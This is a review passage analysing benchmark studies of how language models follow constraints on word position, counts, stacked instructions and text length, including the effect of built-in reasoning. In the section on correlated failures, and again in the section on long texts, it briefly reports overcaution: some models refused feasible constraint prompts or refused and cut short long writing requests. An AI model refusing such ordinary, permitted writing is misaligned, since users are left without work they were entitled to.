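Feedback helped with some constraints more than others. On words with a fixed last letter, the success rate rose from 62.1% to what the paper prints as "10%", presumably a misprint for 100%. But words with several fixed letters, sentences with an exact number of characters, and sentences with several fixed words remained difficult.

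An error in a sentence with several fixed words is hard to fix even when the writer knows exactly what it is. In "I like soft sand because the beach is good for math", removing "for" ruins the sense, and removing a word before "beach" moves "beach" to the wrong position. The writer has to rethink everything after "beach" or start again. A word with the wrong last letter is easier to fix, because the model can try another word.

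### What the position effect says about planning

The position effect is what one would expect from a model that plans too little. The model can write a required first word and carry on from there, but to end on a required last word, it has to choose the earlier words with that ending in mind. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the same point about exact lengths, rhymes and fixed endings, which are easy to ask for but require reasoning about how the text could continue. GPT-3.5's sentence about mankind fits this explanation. It reads smoothly and has a familiar sort of ending, but it has already used up its ten words by the time it gets to "the betterment of".

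COLLIE-v1 was not designed to isolate planning, however, and most of its difficult structures also involve other skills. The four hardest all include an exact count. Two of them, the 82-character sentence and the paragraph of four sentences with 10 to 15 words each, don't fix any words, so a writer who could keep count would need to plan only a little, near the end of each sentence. The models still failed, so bad counting may be enough to explain a low score. It could also explain the failures on sentences with several fixed words, because a model that loses count can miss the seventh position even if it has prepared well to put "beach" there.

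Spelling complicates the single-word tasks because a model works in tokens and has no direct view of, say, a word's eighth letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that longer words were harder for everyone, but much more so for models. People succeeded on 69% of words with seven or more letters, while small models succeeded on 0.3%. COLLIE's word tasks also leave very little choice. One, taken from "uncooperative", asks for a 13-letter word with "o" in fourth place, "r" in eighth and "i" in eleventh. A writer can often rephrase a sentence to make room for a word, but can solve this task only by finding one of the few words that fit.

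The prompts about first and last words are better evidence, since they involve no spelling and little counting, but they differ in more than position. One first-word prompt asks for sentences that begin with "The", which many sentences do anyway. One last-word prompt, taken from a biography of a composer, asks for four sentences that end in "Galuppi", "1745", "1746" and "1746". Every ending also has to be right for the answer to count. If a model got each ending right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three endings right in only 51% of its three-sentence answers, which is in the middle of GPT-4's range of 40% to 60%. GPT-4 may therefore have been considerably better at reaching a single given word than its scores suggest.

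Fixed last sentences are weaker evidence about planning than fixed last words. A model can add a complete sentence to almost any paragraph and stay grammatical, even if the join is awkward, so nothing earlier in the paragraph can make the constraint impossible to meet. Some of the required sentences are very long, and the model has to copy them exactly, so copying errors could account for some of the failures. The program that decides where sentences end could also cause some, particularly with an ending like "T. CAMPBELL".

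COLLIE's results therefore fit the planning explanation but don't establish it. Sakai and colleagues' experiment with reordered words is more informative on this point, because it kept the words the same and involved no counting.

The position effect persisted after GPT-4. Grand and colleagues found that GPT-4o included given words almost perfectly but struggled to place them anywhere other than the start of a sentence, and could not count characters reliably. Its sentences were generally fluent but broke the constraints. On the same tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored almost perfectly, and a model with about a billion parameters approached o1's level on sentences when a search program guided its writing.

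## The same tests with and without reasoning before the answer

o1's near-perfect scores on COLLIE's sentence tasks turned out to be typical of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares five reasoning models, all run at high reasoning effort, with the three GPT-4.1 models, which answer directly. The announcement also covers two other tests of instruction following. MultiChallenge tests whether a model makes proper use of earlier messages in a conversation, and an internal OpenAI test consists of difficult instructions drawn from developers' feedback.

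| Model | Reasons first | COLLIE | MultiChallenge | Internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 99.0% | 69.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 98.5% | 62.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 96.9% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| o3 | Yes | 98.4% | 60.4% | 47.4% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 96.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 65.8% | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 54.6% | 42.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | No | 42.5% | 31.1% | 31.6% |

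GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest of the GPT-5 models, scored 31 points higher on COLLIE than GPT-4.1, which is presumably much larger. The gap between the largest and smallest models was 23 points for those that answer directly but only two points for the GPT-5 models, partly because scores so close to 100% can't differ much.

GPT-5 scored much lower on the other two tests, and GPT-4.1 beat o3 and o4-mini on the internal one. One likely reason is that COLLIE's constraints are easy to check. A model can count the words in a draft, but it has no equally simple way to check whether it has understood what a developer meant.

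COLLIE no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. A model that scores 99% fails about 20 of the 2,080 prompts. GPT-5 is still first on an undated leaderboard on the website LLM Stats, which lists only ten models and uses scores supplied by their developers.

OpenAI's scores don't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 also differ in their training. A COLLIE score for GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "minimal" would have made a better comparison, but the announcement doesn't include one.

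### What a draft makes possible

GPT-3.5 failed COLLIE's request for a sentence of at most ten words with "mankind" third from the end. A model that reasons first can start from the ending. Two words have to follow "mankind", and "so far" would do. The model might then draft this:

> Vaccines have probably been the greatest gift to mankind so far.

Numbering the words shows that there are eleven, one too many. Dropping "probably", the easiest word to cut, leaves ten, with "mankind" in eighth place. The model then only has to copy the sentence into its answer, whereas a model that answers directly can't remove "probably" once it has written it.

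Drafts also help when the difficulty is counting, as in COLLIE's request for a sentence of exactly 82 characters. Consider this attempt:

> The old ferry left the harbor at dawn and reached the island just before the storm.

The sentence reaches 82 characters at the "m" of "storm", which leaves no room for the period. A model that writes a draft first can spell the sentence out letter by letter, find that it is one character too long, and change "dawn" to "six".

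Both drafts are invented for illustration. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so we can't tell from the scores whether the gain on COLLIE comes mainly from planning endings or from better counting.

### CTGBench and its token limit

Scores were much lower on *CTGBench*, a 2026 Stanford University course project by Weng, Weng and Cheng. It tested five models on 1,837 prompts with three types of constraint. A local constraint applies to each word as the model writes it, such as starting every word with "A". A global constraint depends on the whole text, such as a length of exactly 20 words. A hybrid prompt combines one of each, such as a 300-character movie review without the letter "e".

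| Constraints | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 76.2% | 65.6% | 56.2% | 61.3% | 41.9% | 60.2% |
| Global | 45.2% | 24.6% | 15.0% | 22.8% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| Hybrid | 25.1% | 16.0% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| All prompts | 37.0% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 20.8% | 11.1% | 22.0% |

Weng and colleagues attribute these failures to "planning myopia", meaning that a model chooses each word to fit the text so far, without regard to what has to come later. They call this a fundamental limitation of autoregressive models, but reasoning models are also autoregressive and nearly always succeed on COLLIE. The limitation, if it is one, therefore applies at most to models that answer without reasoning first.

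The models in CTGBench had little room to work before answering, because Weng and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens. A 300-character review takes roughly 70 tokens, so a model could fit in a few drafts, but spelling out a single draft to count its characters could use most of the limit. Claude's built-in reasoning was also probably off. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5's extended thinking had a fixed temperature of 1.0 in the Spelling Bee experiments of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*.

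The low scores on global constraints don't isolate planning either, because bad counting could explain many of them, as on COLLIE. Hybrid prompts, which combine local and global constraints, had an average score of 14.7%. That is close to the 14.3% expected if a model met local constraints 60.2% of the time and global ones 23.7% of the time, independently of each other. The comparison is rough because the hybrid prompts don't reuse exactly the same constraints, but it gives no sign that combining the two types caused extra difficulty for the average model. It may have done so for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 25% when the same calculation predicts 34%.

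Many of the failures were near misses. When a prompt required every word to end in "-ly", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "Yearly supply naturally flows slowly, steadily, orderly, downwardly", in which only "flows" breaks the rule. A model that checked its draft word by word could have caught this error. A judge rated the coherence of failed answers at 2.42 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.90 for successful ones.

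Weng and colleagues also trained the two Llama models on sampled answers that had passed. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 19 points on local constraints but only 3 points on global ones. Llama-3.3-70B gained 6 points on local constraints and lost about 1 point on global ones. These results fit the view that a model doesn't learn to plan or count just by training on finished answers, though the researchers tried only one training method.

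### When reasoning gets in the way

Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave models the IFEval prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering. With the added instruction, 13 of the 14 models satisfied a smaller share of the constraints. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. On ComplexBench, a harder test in which some constraints depend on others, every model did worse when told to reason first.

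Reasoning lowered scores much less in models with built-in reasoning than in models prompted to reason step by step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval with its reasoning off and 90.2% with it on. Prompting a model to reason step by step is a poor substitute for training it to reason, because the prompt adds another instruction to follow without giving the model practice at using its reasoning to improve the answer.

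Li and colleagues also read the answers to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with unusual requests, such as using the letter "q" six times or exactly 15 capitalized words. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or when it added something seemingly helpful, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

At least one of Li and colleagues' examples is unconvincing. The prompt asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat the request and then propose a name for a fashion company. The model left out the repetition when it answered directly and included it when it reasoned first, so they count this as a case where reasoning helped. But the model never mentioned the repetition in its reasoning, and it chose the name "Cipher" there but proposed "Thread" in its answer, so it may have included the repetition by chance.

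Checking a finished answer worked better for strong models than thinking beforehand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% when it answered directly and 92.1% when Li and colleagues had it review its answer and revise it if necessary. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 85.2% to 88.3%. Very small models got worse. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, dropped from 49.0% to 34.9%, perhaps because it was no better at judging an answer than at writing one.

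*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that even models trained to reason often failed to meet constraints. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 math problems, each with one to three checkable constraints, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

The models were less likely to meet the constraints when they reasoned for longer, but this may be because harder problems also tend to need more reasoning. Fu and colleagues therefore forced a small model to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it met. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all of them 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%, but the share of math problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.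 A reminder wouldn't help a model that was unable to meet the constraints, so many of the failures were probably due to neglect. Chen and Wan's experiment with giving keywords more weight in attention also suggests this.

Training may also make models more likely to neglect constraints. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to math problems, and its average score on math tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, while the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. The training rewarded correct math but not compliance with unrelated rules, such as those about commas.

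These results are compatible with the high scores on COLLIE, where meeting the constraints is the whole task and there is little else to reason about. In MathIF, the reasoning is mostly about a math problem, and the model can fail to apply the constraints because they are secondary. Also, few of MathIF's constraints require planning.

### Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

A fairer comparison changes only the reasoning. Some models let users switch it on or off without changing the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five such Qwen3 models on IFEval in both modes. Reasoning lowered their all-constraints rates by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but on 10% to 20% of the prompts a model passed in one mode and failed in the other.

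Senthil Kumar then grouped IFEval's 25 types of instruction by how reasoning affected them. Five types mostly improved, including word counts, letter counts and starting a particular paragraph with a given word. Nine got worse, including writing in lowercase, avoiding commas and ending with an exact phrase. The pass rate rose by 5.3 points for the first group and fell by 8.5 points for the second.

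Grouping the constraint types by their results guarantees a difference between the groups, so the same groups had to be tested on other models. Senthil Kumar tested them on four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. With reasoning on, pass rates rose by 11 to 20 points for the first group and fell by 5 to 10 points for the second. The all-constraints rate rose for three of the models and did not fall for the fourth, so whether reasoning helps overall can depend on the model even when the pattern across constraints is the same.

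Part of the loss came from longer answers, which have more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss in the second group shrank to about 2 points. This comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it doesn't show how much of the loss length caused.

Senthil Kumar's findings largely agree with those of Li and colleagues, who also saw reasoning help with letter counts and hurt with commas and lowercase. But Li and colleagues found that reasoning helps models put an answer in quotation marks, while Senthil Kumar found that it makes them worse at this.

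Most of the constraints in the first group, which Senthil Kumar calls "planning", are about counting or organizing a text. A writer can meet a minimum word count, for example, by adding words at the end, whatever came before. None of IFEval's instructions fixes the last word of a sentence. The closest one requires an exact closing phrase, which can follow almost any text, and it belongs to the group that got worse. The study is good evidence that reasoning helps with counts and structure, but it doesn't test whether reasoning helps a model write a sentence that has to end with a given word.

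Reasoning about a constraint also did not guarantee meeting it. Senthil Kumar used a program built for ranking search results to score how relevant each model's reasoning was to the constraint. In the group that improved, these scores had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). The measure is crude, since a model can mention a word count in its reasoning without counting any words.

Senthil Kumar recorded a model's internal signals as it read a prompt in the mode where it passed, either with or without reasoning, then copied them into the run where it failed. In the group that reasoning made worse, at least one such copy repaired the failure in 52% of cases, compared with only 31% in the group that reasoning improved. This suggests that some of the improvement depends on the reasoning itself and not just on how the model reads the prompt. But the comparison is uneven, because the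 first group's failures happened with reasoning on and the second group's with it off.

In the Spelling Bee experiments, players list words made from seven given letters, one of which must appear in every word. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* compares five Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on and off, and all six did better with it on. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of listed words that were correct rose by 41 points, and the share of possible answers it found rose by 21. For Qwen3-4B, the gains were 45 and 8 points. Reasoning did more to remove wrong answers than to find new ones, as one would expect if the models used it mainly for checking.

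More reasoning did not always help. One Qwen3 model improved greatly when its reasoning limit rose from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while another got steadily worse as its limit increased. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found similarly mixed results on a counting task, using 90 pairs of runs that compared the same weights with reasoning on and off. Some models could handle 10 to 15 items without reasoning and 70 to 85 with it. The model that lost the most with reasoning on used up its token limit whenever there were more than 40 items.

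In the counting study, sixteen models that had run out of tokens at a limit of 8,192 ran out at nearly the same counts with four times as many tokens. A higher limit might therefore not help every model on CTGBench, although CTGBench's limit of 512 was far lower. The counting study also checked how many reasoning tokens each model used, because several providers apply reasoning even when a user turns it off. Without that check, a comparison between "on" and "off" may be between two amounts of reasoning.

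Reasoning made a much larger difference on a related task, planning actions. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested models on 1,000 problems in Bangla about things like clinic appointments and ferry journeys. The answers are schedules, routes and similar plans in JSON. Qwen3.5-27B solved 30.9% of the problems without reasoning and 80.3% with it. Without reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter model scored only 28 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter version. But reasoning also made the model less reliable at producing the exact form required, as it did on IFEval. The share of answers in the wrong format rose from zero to 5.8%.

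## Experiments that add constraints or lengthen the text

COLLIE's 13 structures each combine a fixed set of constraints, so its scores can't show how performance changes as the number of constraints grows. Other researchers vary one quantity and keep the rest of the test as constant as they can. Some add constraints to a prompt one at a time, and others ask for increasingly long texts.

### From one constraint to ten

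*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind. Each task starts as a simple request and gains one constraint at each of five levels. For instance, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films and then for five Chinese films released before 1990. GPT-4 succeeded on 84.7% of the prompts with one constraint and met all five constraints on 61.9% of the prompts with five. Vicuna-7B fell from 60.8% to 23.9%.

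The decline was uneven, since GPT-4 did slightly better with four constraints than with three. The grading may also have hidden some of the decline. Nearly half of the prompts are open-ended, so Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. It agreed with human experts in 88% of a sample of 100 cases, but a model judge can pass too many answers as constraints are added. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with a rule-based checker on prompts with ten constraints. The judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while the checker passed 21.3%.

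Harada and colleagues built a better-controlled test, ManyIFEval, from IFEval's checkable instructions. They used the same 216 writing tasks throughout and gave each between one and ten compatible constraints.

| Model | All met, one constraint | All met, five | All met, ten | Per-constraint rate with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
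| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 63% | 19% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 71% | 38% | 92% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 97% | 81% | 53% | 94% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 3 points with one constraint and 25 with ten. This difference may help explain why Senthil Kumar found little overall benefit from reasoning on IFEval, where no prompt has more than three instructions.

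Few of these constraints require planning. They cover features such as keywords, bullet points, capital letters and commas, and a writer can fix most mistakes without changing the rest of the text. Models can therefore fail on long lists of constraints even when no early word has made a later requirement impossible to meet.

GPT-4o met 94% of constraints when each was given alone. If adding constraints made none of them harder and failures were independent, it would meet ten at once 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), but it did so only 21% of the time. With ten constraints, its per-constraint rate fell to 85%, and 0.85¹⁰ is 20%, close to the actual result. So each constraint became harder to meet in a longer list, but failing one did little to predict whether the same answer would fail another. Across six models, predictions for ten constraints were off by an average of 34 points when based on the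 rates for single constraints, and by 2 points when based on the rates within the longer list.

### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva's August 2026 study is the most detailed of this kind. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint and puts 1 to 12 of them in each prompt. A program draws a set at random, rejects it if the constraints conflict, and shuffles the order. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using only words of up to eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Checkers grade everything, and testing 15 models produced 369,753 individual results.

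Vasileva kept the settings the same regardless of how many constraints a prompt had. An exact word count, for example, always fell between 40 and 60. At twelve constraints the program rejected about 98% of the sets it drew, so types that often conflict with others became rarer in the long prompts. The average difficulty of the constraints, measured by how often models met each one on its own, did not change noticeably with the number of constraints.

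With k constraints in the prompt, the per-constraint rate, averaged over all 15 models, closely follows

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Vasileva's formula multiplies the rate by 0.922 for each extra constraint. With eight constraints, it gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or about 41%, and the measured rate was 40.7%. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints and then tested it on prompts with nine to twelve, where its average error was 0.2 percentage points. The all-constraints rate fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight.

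| Model | Per-constraint rate, one constraint | Per-constraint rate, eight | All-constraints rate, all prompts | Falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 64.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 7.2% | 1 |

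The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model met all of them on fewer than half of the prompts. For 12 of the 15 models, this number was three or lower.

These limits depend on how hard the constraints are, so a statement such as "models can follow seven constraints" means little without a description of the constraints. Vasileva chose settings that models in a pilot study met 20% to 80% of the time, which leaves out the easy requests found in many real prompts. Harada and colleagues used easier constraints, and o3-mini still succeeded on 78% of their prompts with ten constraints. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the much simpler task of replacing certain words with others in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules before its share of correct replacements dropped below 95%.

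### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so that the chance of meeting all the constraints is roughly the product of the separate rates. The averages don't fit this. With eight constraints, each met 41% of the time, the product is 0.41⁸, or 0.08%. The observed rate of meeting all eight is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over models of unequal ability. If each model's failures were independent, GPT-5.5's per-constraint rate of 80.2% would give it an all-constraints rate of 17% with eight constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus would get 3.7%, and none of the others would reach 1%. These 15 predictions average 1.5%, far above 0.08%, because a strong model raises the average much more than a weak one can lower it.

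Prompts vary in difficulty too. When a prompt had a single constraint, models succeeded 94% of the time on the easiest third of prompts and 44% on the hardest third. Longer prompts also differ in how many easy constraints they contain. If models met each constraint 80% of the time in half of the prompts and 2% of the time in the other half, the average would be 41%, but they would meet all eight constraints in 8.4% of prompts, even if failures within each prompt were independent.

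Some failures do occur together, however. An answer with the wrong number of sentences can break both a sentence-count constraint and an acrostic constraint, which requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word. These two failures had a correlation of 0.50, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. A model that refuses to write the text also fails many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts that they failed. Trouble extracting the answer from some models' output had a similar effect.

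The gap also appears within single models. With six constraints, GPT-5.5's per-constraint success rate was 85.8%. Multiplying that rate across all six gives an expected success rate of 40%, but the model succeeded on at least half of the prompts. With five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus also succeeded on at least half, compared with an expected 33%. Differences between models can't explain these results, so some prompts must be harder than others, failures must tend to occur together in the same response, or both.

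Vasileva's main evidence that constraints fail independently is that the correlation between two constraints' failures averaged only 0.067. But even a correlation this small matters over eight constraints. If each is met 41% of the time, the chance of meeting all eight is 0.08% under independence, but about 0.5% under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model in which every pair has this correlation. Vasileva also took the median across language models for each pair, which hides strong clustering of failures if only a few models have it.

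A low correlation between failures doesn't rule out interference between constraints, either. It measures whether two failures coincide, not whether adding one constraint makes another harder to meet. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for such interference among 22 constraints. They excluded 15 pairs that are logically impossible to satisfy together. Of the remaining 216, they report that about 12% failed together more often than their separate failure rates predict, although their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% ends slightly below that figure. One such pair required exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions", and the model never met both requirements in the same answer, although they are compatible.

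Anand and Chattaraj also put up to 20 constraints in a prompt, and the share of constraints that GPT-5-mini satisfied fell from 96% to 20%. Much of that fall was unavoidable because they did not remove conflicting constraints. For example, a request for JSON alone rules out nine of the others.

### A gradual decline

Vasileva calls the fall in the all-constraints rate a "phase transition". In physics, this usually means an abrupt change at a particular point, as when water freezes. The curve that Vasileva fits to the all-constraints rate has no such point:

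all-constraints rate = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003.

Apart from the formula's tiny constant, each extra constraint leaves about 69% of the previous rate, whether it is the second or the tenth. The formula gives 69% with one constraint, 47% with two, 23% with four and 5% with eight. The largest drop in percentage points comes with the second constraint. Vasileva places the breakdown beyond five or six constraints, roughly where the two best models fall below 50%. But any steadily declining curve crosses 50% somewhere, so "compounding decline" would be a better name.

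An average over 15 models can hide sudden drops in some of them. IFScale, a benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included almost all of the words up to a certain number, then quickly got worse. GPT-4.1 declined linearly, and GPT-4o declined most steeply at the start. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. A sharp bend in a model's curve is better evidence for a limit on how many constraints it can keep track of, though IFScale scores each word separately rather than requiring all of them at once.

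### Which constraints fail first

In Vasileva's tests, success rates fell as the list of constraints grew. Relative to its starting value, the rate fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure and sentence order as for lexical ones. The easiest constraint to keep following was a ban on a single word, which models obeyed 90% of the time overall, and this rate hardly fell in longer lists. They obeyed a ban on repeating any word 28% of the time.

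Vasileva attributes this to the effort of following a rule throughout a text. The checkers also gave partial credit, and success tended to decline fastest on constraints with a large gap between partial credit and outright success (a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope). For example, answers averaged 79% partial credit for not repeating words. Vasileva takes such gaps to mean that models understand a rule but fail to follow it consistently. The gaps may also reflect how many chances a model has to break the rule. A 50-word answer has dozens of chances to repeat a word, and it fails if it repeats even one.

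Two of the 36 types come close to testing planning. In an acrostic, the first letters of the sentences spell a word. The other type uses the first letter of the *last* word in each sentence instead. Models succeeded on 50% of the acrostics and 20% of the last-word versions. Vasileva doesn't discuss this comparison, but the difference resembles COLLIE's position effect, and both tasks need one sentence per letter. The comparison is imperfect because acrostics are common in ordinary writing and the other form is rare, so models have probably had more practice with acrostics. The two types also appeared in different combinations with other constraints.

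A related constraint requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the one before. Models met it 30% of the time. The success rate on this constraint fell to less than half of its starting level with only four constraints in the prompt. A writer can always copy the last word, but has to end the earlier sentence with a word that can open the next one.

Models can also fail at the end of a text because they forget an instruction. Kutomanov describes a study by Mittal in which models had to follow IFEval's formatting rules while doing increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements at the end of the answer, and hardly fell for bans. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. This suggests that the models had neglected the instruction, as did the result of a similar reminder on MathIF.

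### Prompts that no text can satisfy

Vasileva also wrote prompts with contradictory constraints to see which one a model would give up. When a prompt banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone", models nearly always included the word. When a prompt both required and banned digits, they usually left them out. When a prompt asked for sentences that alternated between short and long but also grew steadily longer or shorter, models tended to alternate, as ordinary prose often does.

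Models favored the other constraint in almost every direct conflict with the letter ban, even though they followed the ban well in long lists of constraints. When asked to rank animals such as "rabbit" and "raven" without using the letter "r", they gave the correct ranking 33% of the time and avoided the letter 7% of the time. Vasileva suggests that models favor the constraint they have put more work into, but notes that the result comes from only three prompts. A simpler explanation is that models can't write a sensible answer about a rabbit without naming it.

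### Planning first, checking afterwards and trying again

Vasileva tried three ways to slow the decline, each on three models. The first, an instruction to plan before writing, made almost no difference. With the instruction, each extra constraint reduced the per-constraint rate to 95.2% of its previous value, compared with 94.8% in a length-matched control without it. The strongest model did slightly worse with the plan. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 always followed the instruction, so ignoring it can't explain their results, but DeepSeek V4 Pro followed it only 56% of the time.

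Asking a model to check and revise its answer worked a little better. The all-constraints rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. Generating five answers and keeping any that passed helped more, adding at most 22 to 24 points for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. If the tries had been independent, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points. As with GPT-4 on COLLIE, each model kept failing on the same prompts, even though almost all of its answers were different. Where checking or retrying helped, models could handle one or two more constraints before falling below 50%.

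Rewriting the prompt can help weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn the list of constraints into a grouped checklist, with instructions on which to favor in a conflict. On prompts with 8 to 20 constraints, GPT-5-mini's rate of satisfying individual constraints rose by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 3, but Sonnet's did not improve.

Vasileva reports that Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro spent tokens on step-by-step reasoning before they answered, even though the prompts didn't ask for it. An instruction to plan may add little for a model that already reasons by default, so these results don't show that planning is useless. The study doesn't give a reasoning-effort setting for any model.

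The limit on output mattered more than the instruction. Most models had 4,096 tokens for each response, and reasoning could use these up before the answer was complete. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second when Vasileva raised it to 16,384 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at three constraints in the main test but at five in the control condition of the planning experiment, which Vasileva attributes to the larger output budget.

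The 15 scores therefore reflect not only ability but also how much each model reasoned and whether it had room to finish. They indicate how these models performed under these settings, but not how well the best could do with ample reasoning. Harada and colleagues' comparison of o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort is better evidence on that question. More reasoning greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it.

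### Longer texts

Researchers can also make a task harder by changing only the required length. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines 360 tasks with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction (exactly, at most and at least that length), for a total of 10,800 prompts. Half of the tasks are in Chinese, and for these it counts characters instead of words. The tasks are answering questions, summarizing, reasoning and creative writing, all of which allow answers of almost any length.

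Exact matches are rare in long texts, so they score answers by how far off they are. The deviation is

deviation = (actual length − required length) ÷ required length,

and for an exact length the score is

100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the text is too short,

100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if it is too long.

When a prompt asks for 1,000 words, an answer of exactly 1,000 scores 100. An answer of 1,100 words scores 82 and one of 900 scores 61, because a user can cut extra text more easily than add missing text. An answer of 500 words scores 8. Answers that miss the target can still earn points, so the average score is not the share of answers that met the constraint, although *LARFT* (2026), a later paper on training models to follow length instructions, describes it roughly that way.

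| Model | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 35.2 | 95.9 | 68.3 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 37.4 | 90.9 | 86.8 |

When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. Scores were much lower for long texts than for short ones. o3-mini scored above 80 for lengths up to 128 words and above 70 for lengths up to 2,048. No model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

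### Miscounting and stopping early

A model can miss a required length because it miscounts or because it ends the text too soon. Comparing its scores on minimum, maximum and exact lengths helps to separate these causes. A model that counts badly can still satisfy "at least 1,000 words" by writing plenty, so one that falls well short probably stopped early. GPT-4o scored 97.0 on maximum lengths but 72.6 on minimum lengths, which suggests that it stops early. o3-mini did well on both, so its lower score on exact lengths probably comes mostly from imprecise counting.

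Models' tendency to stop early is clearer when the requested text is very long. Zhang and colleagues asked models for at least 32,768 words, or for as much as a model could produce if its limit was lower. Even in the longest tenth of their answers, only seven of the 26 models reached the requested length. Most of the others stopped far below the maximum output their developers advertised, so they hadn't run into that limit. Some models cut the text short or refused to write it. These failures became much more common above 4,096 words and affected more than 10% of answers on average at 8,192 words.

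Training can make a model much better at writing long texts but hardly any better at stopping at an exact length. LongWriter-GLM4-9B, a version of GLM-4-9B trained for long texts, scored 18 points higher than the original on reaching a minimum length but only 2 points higher on exact lengths.

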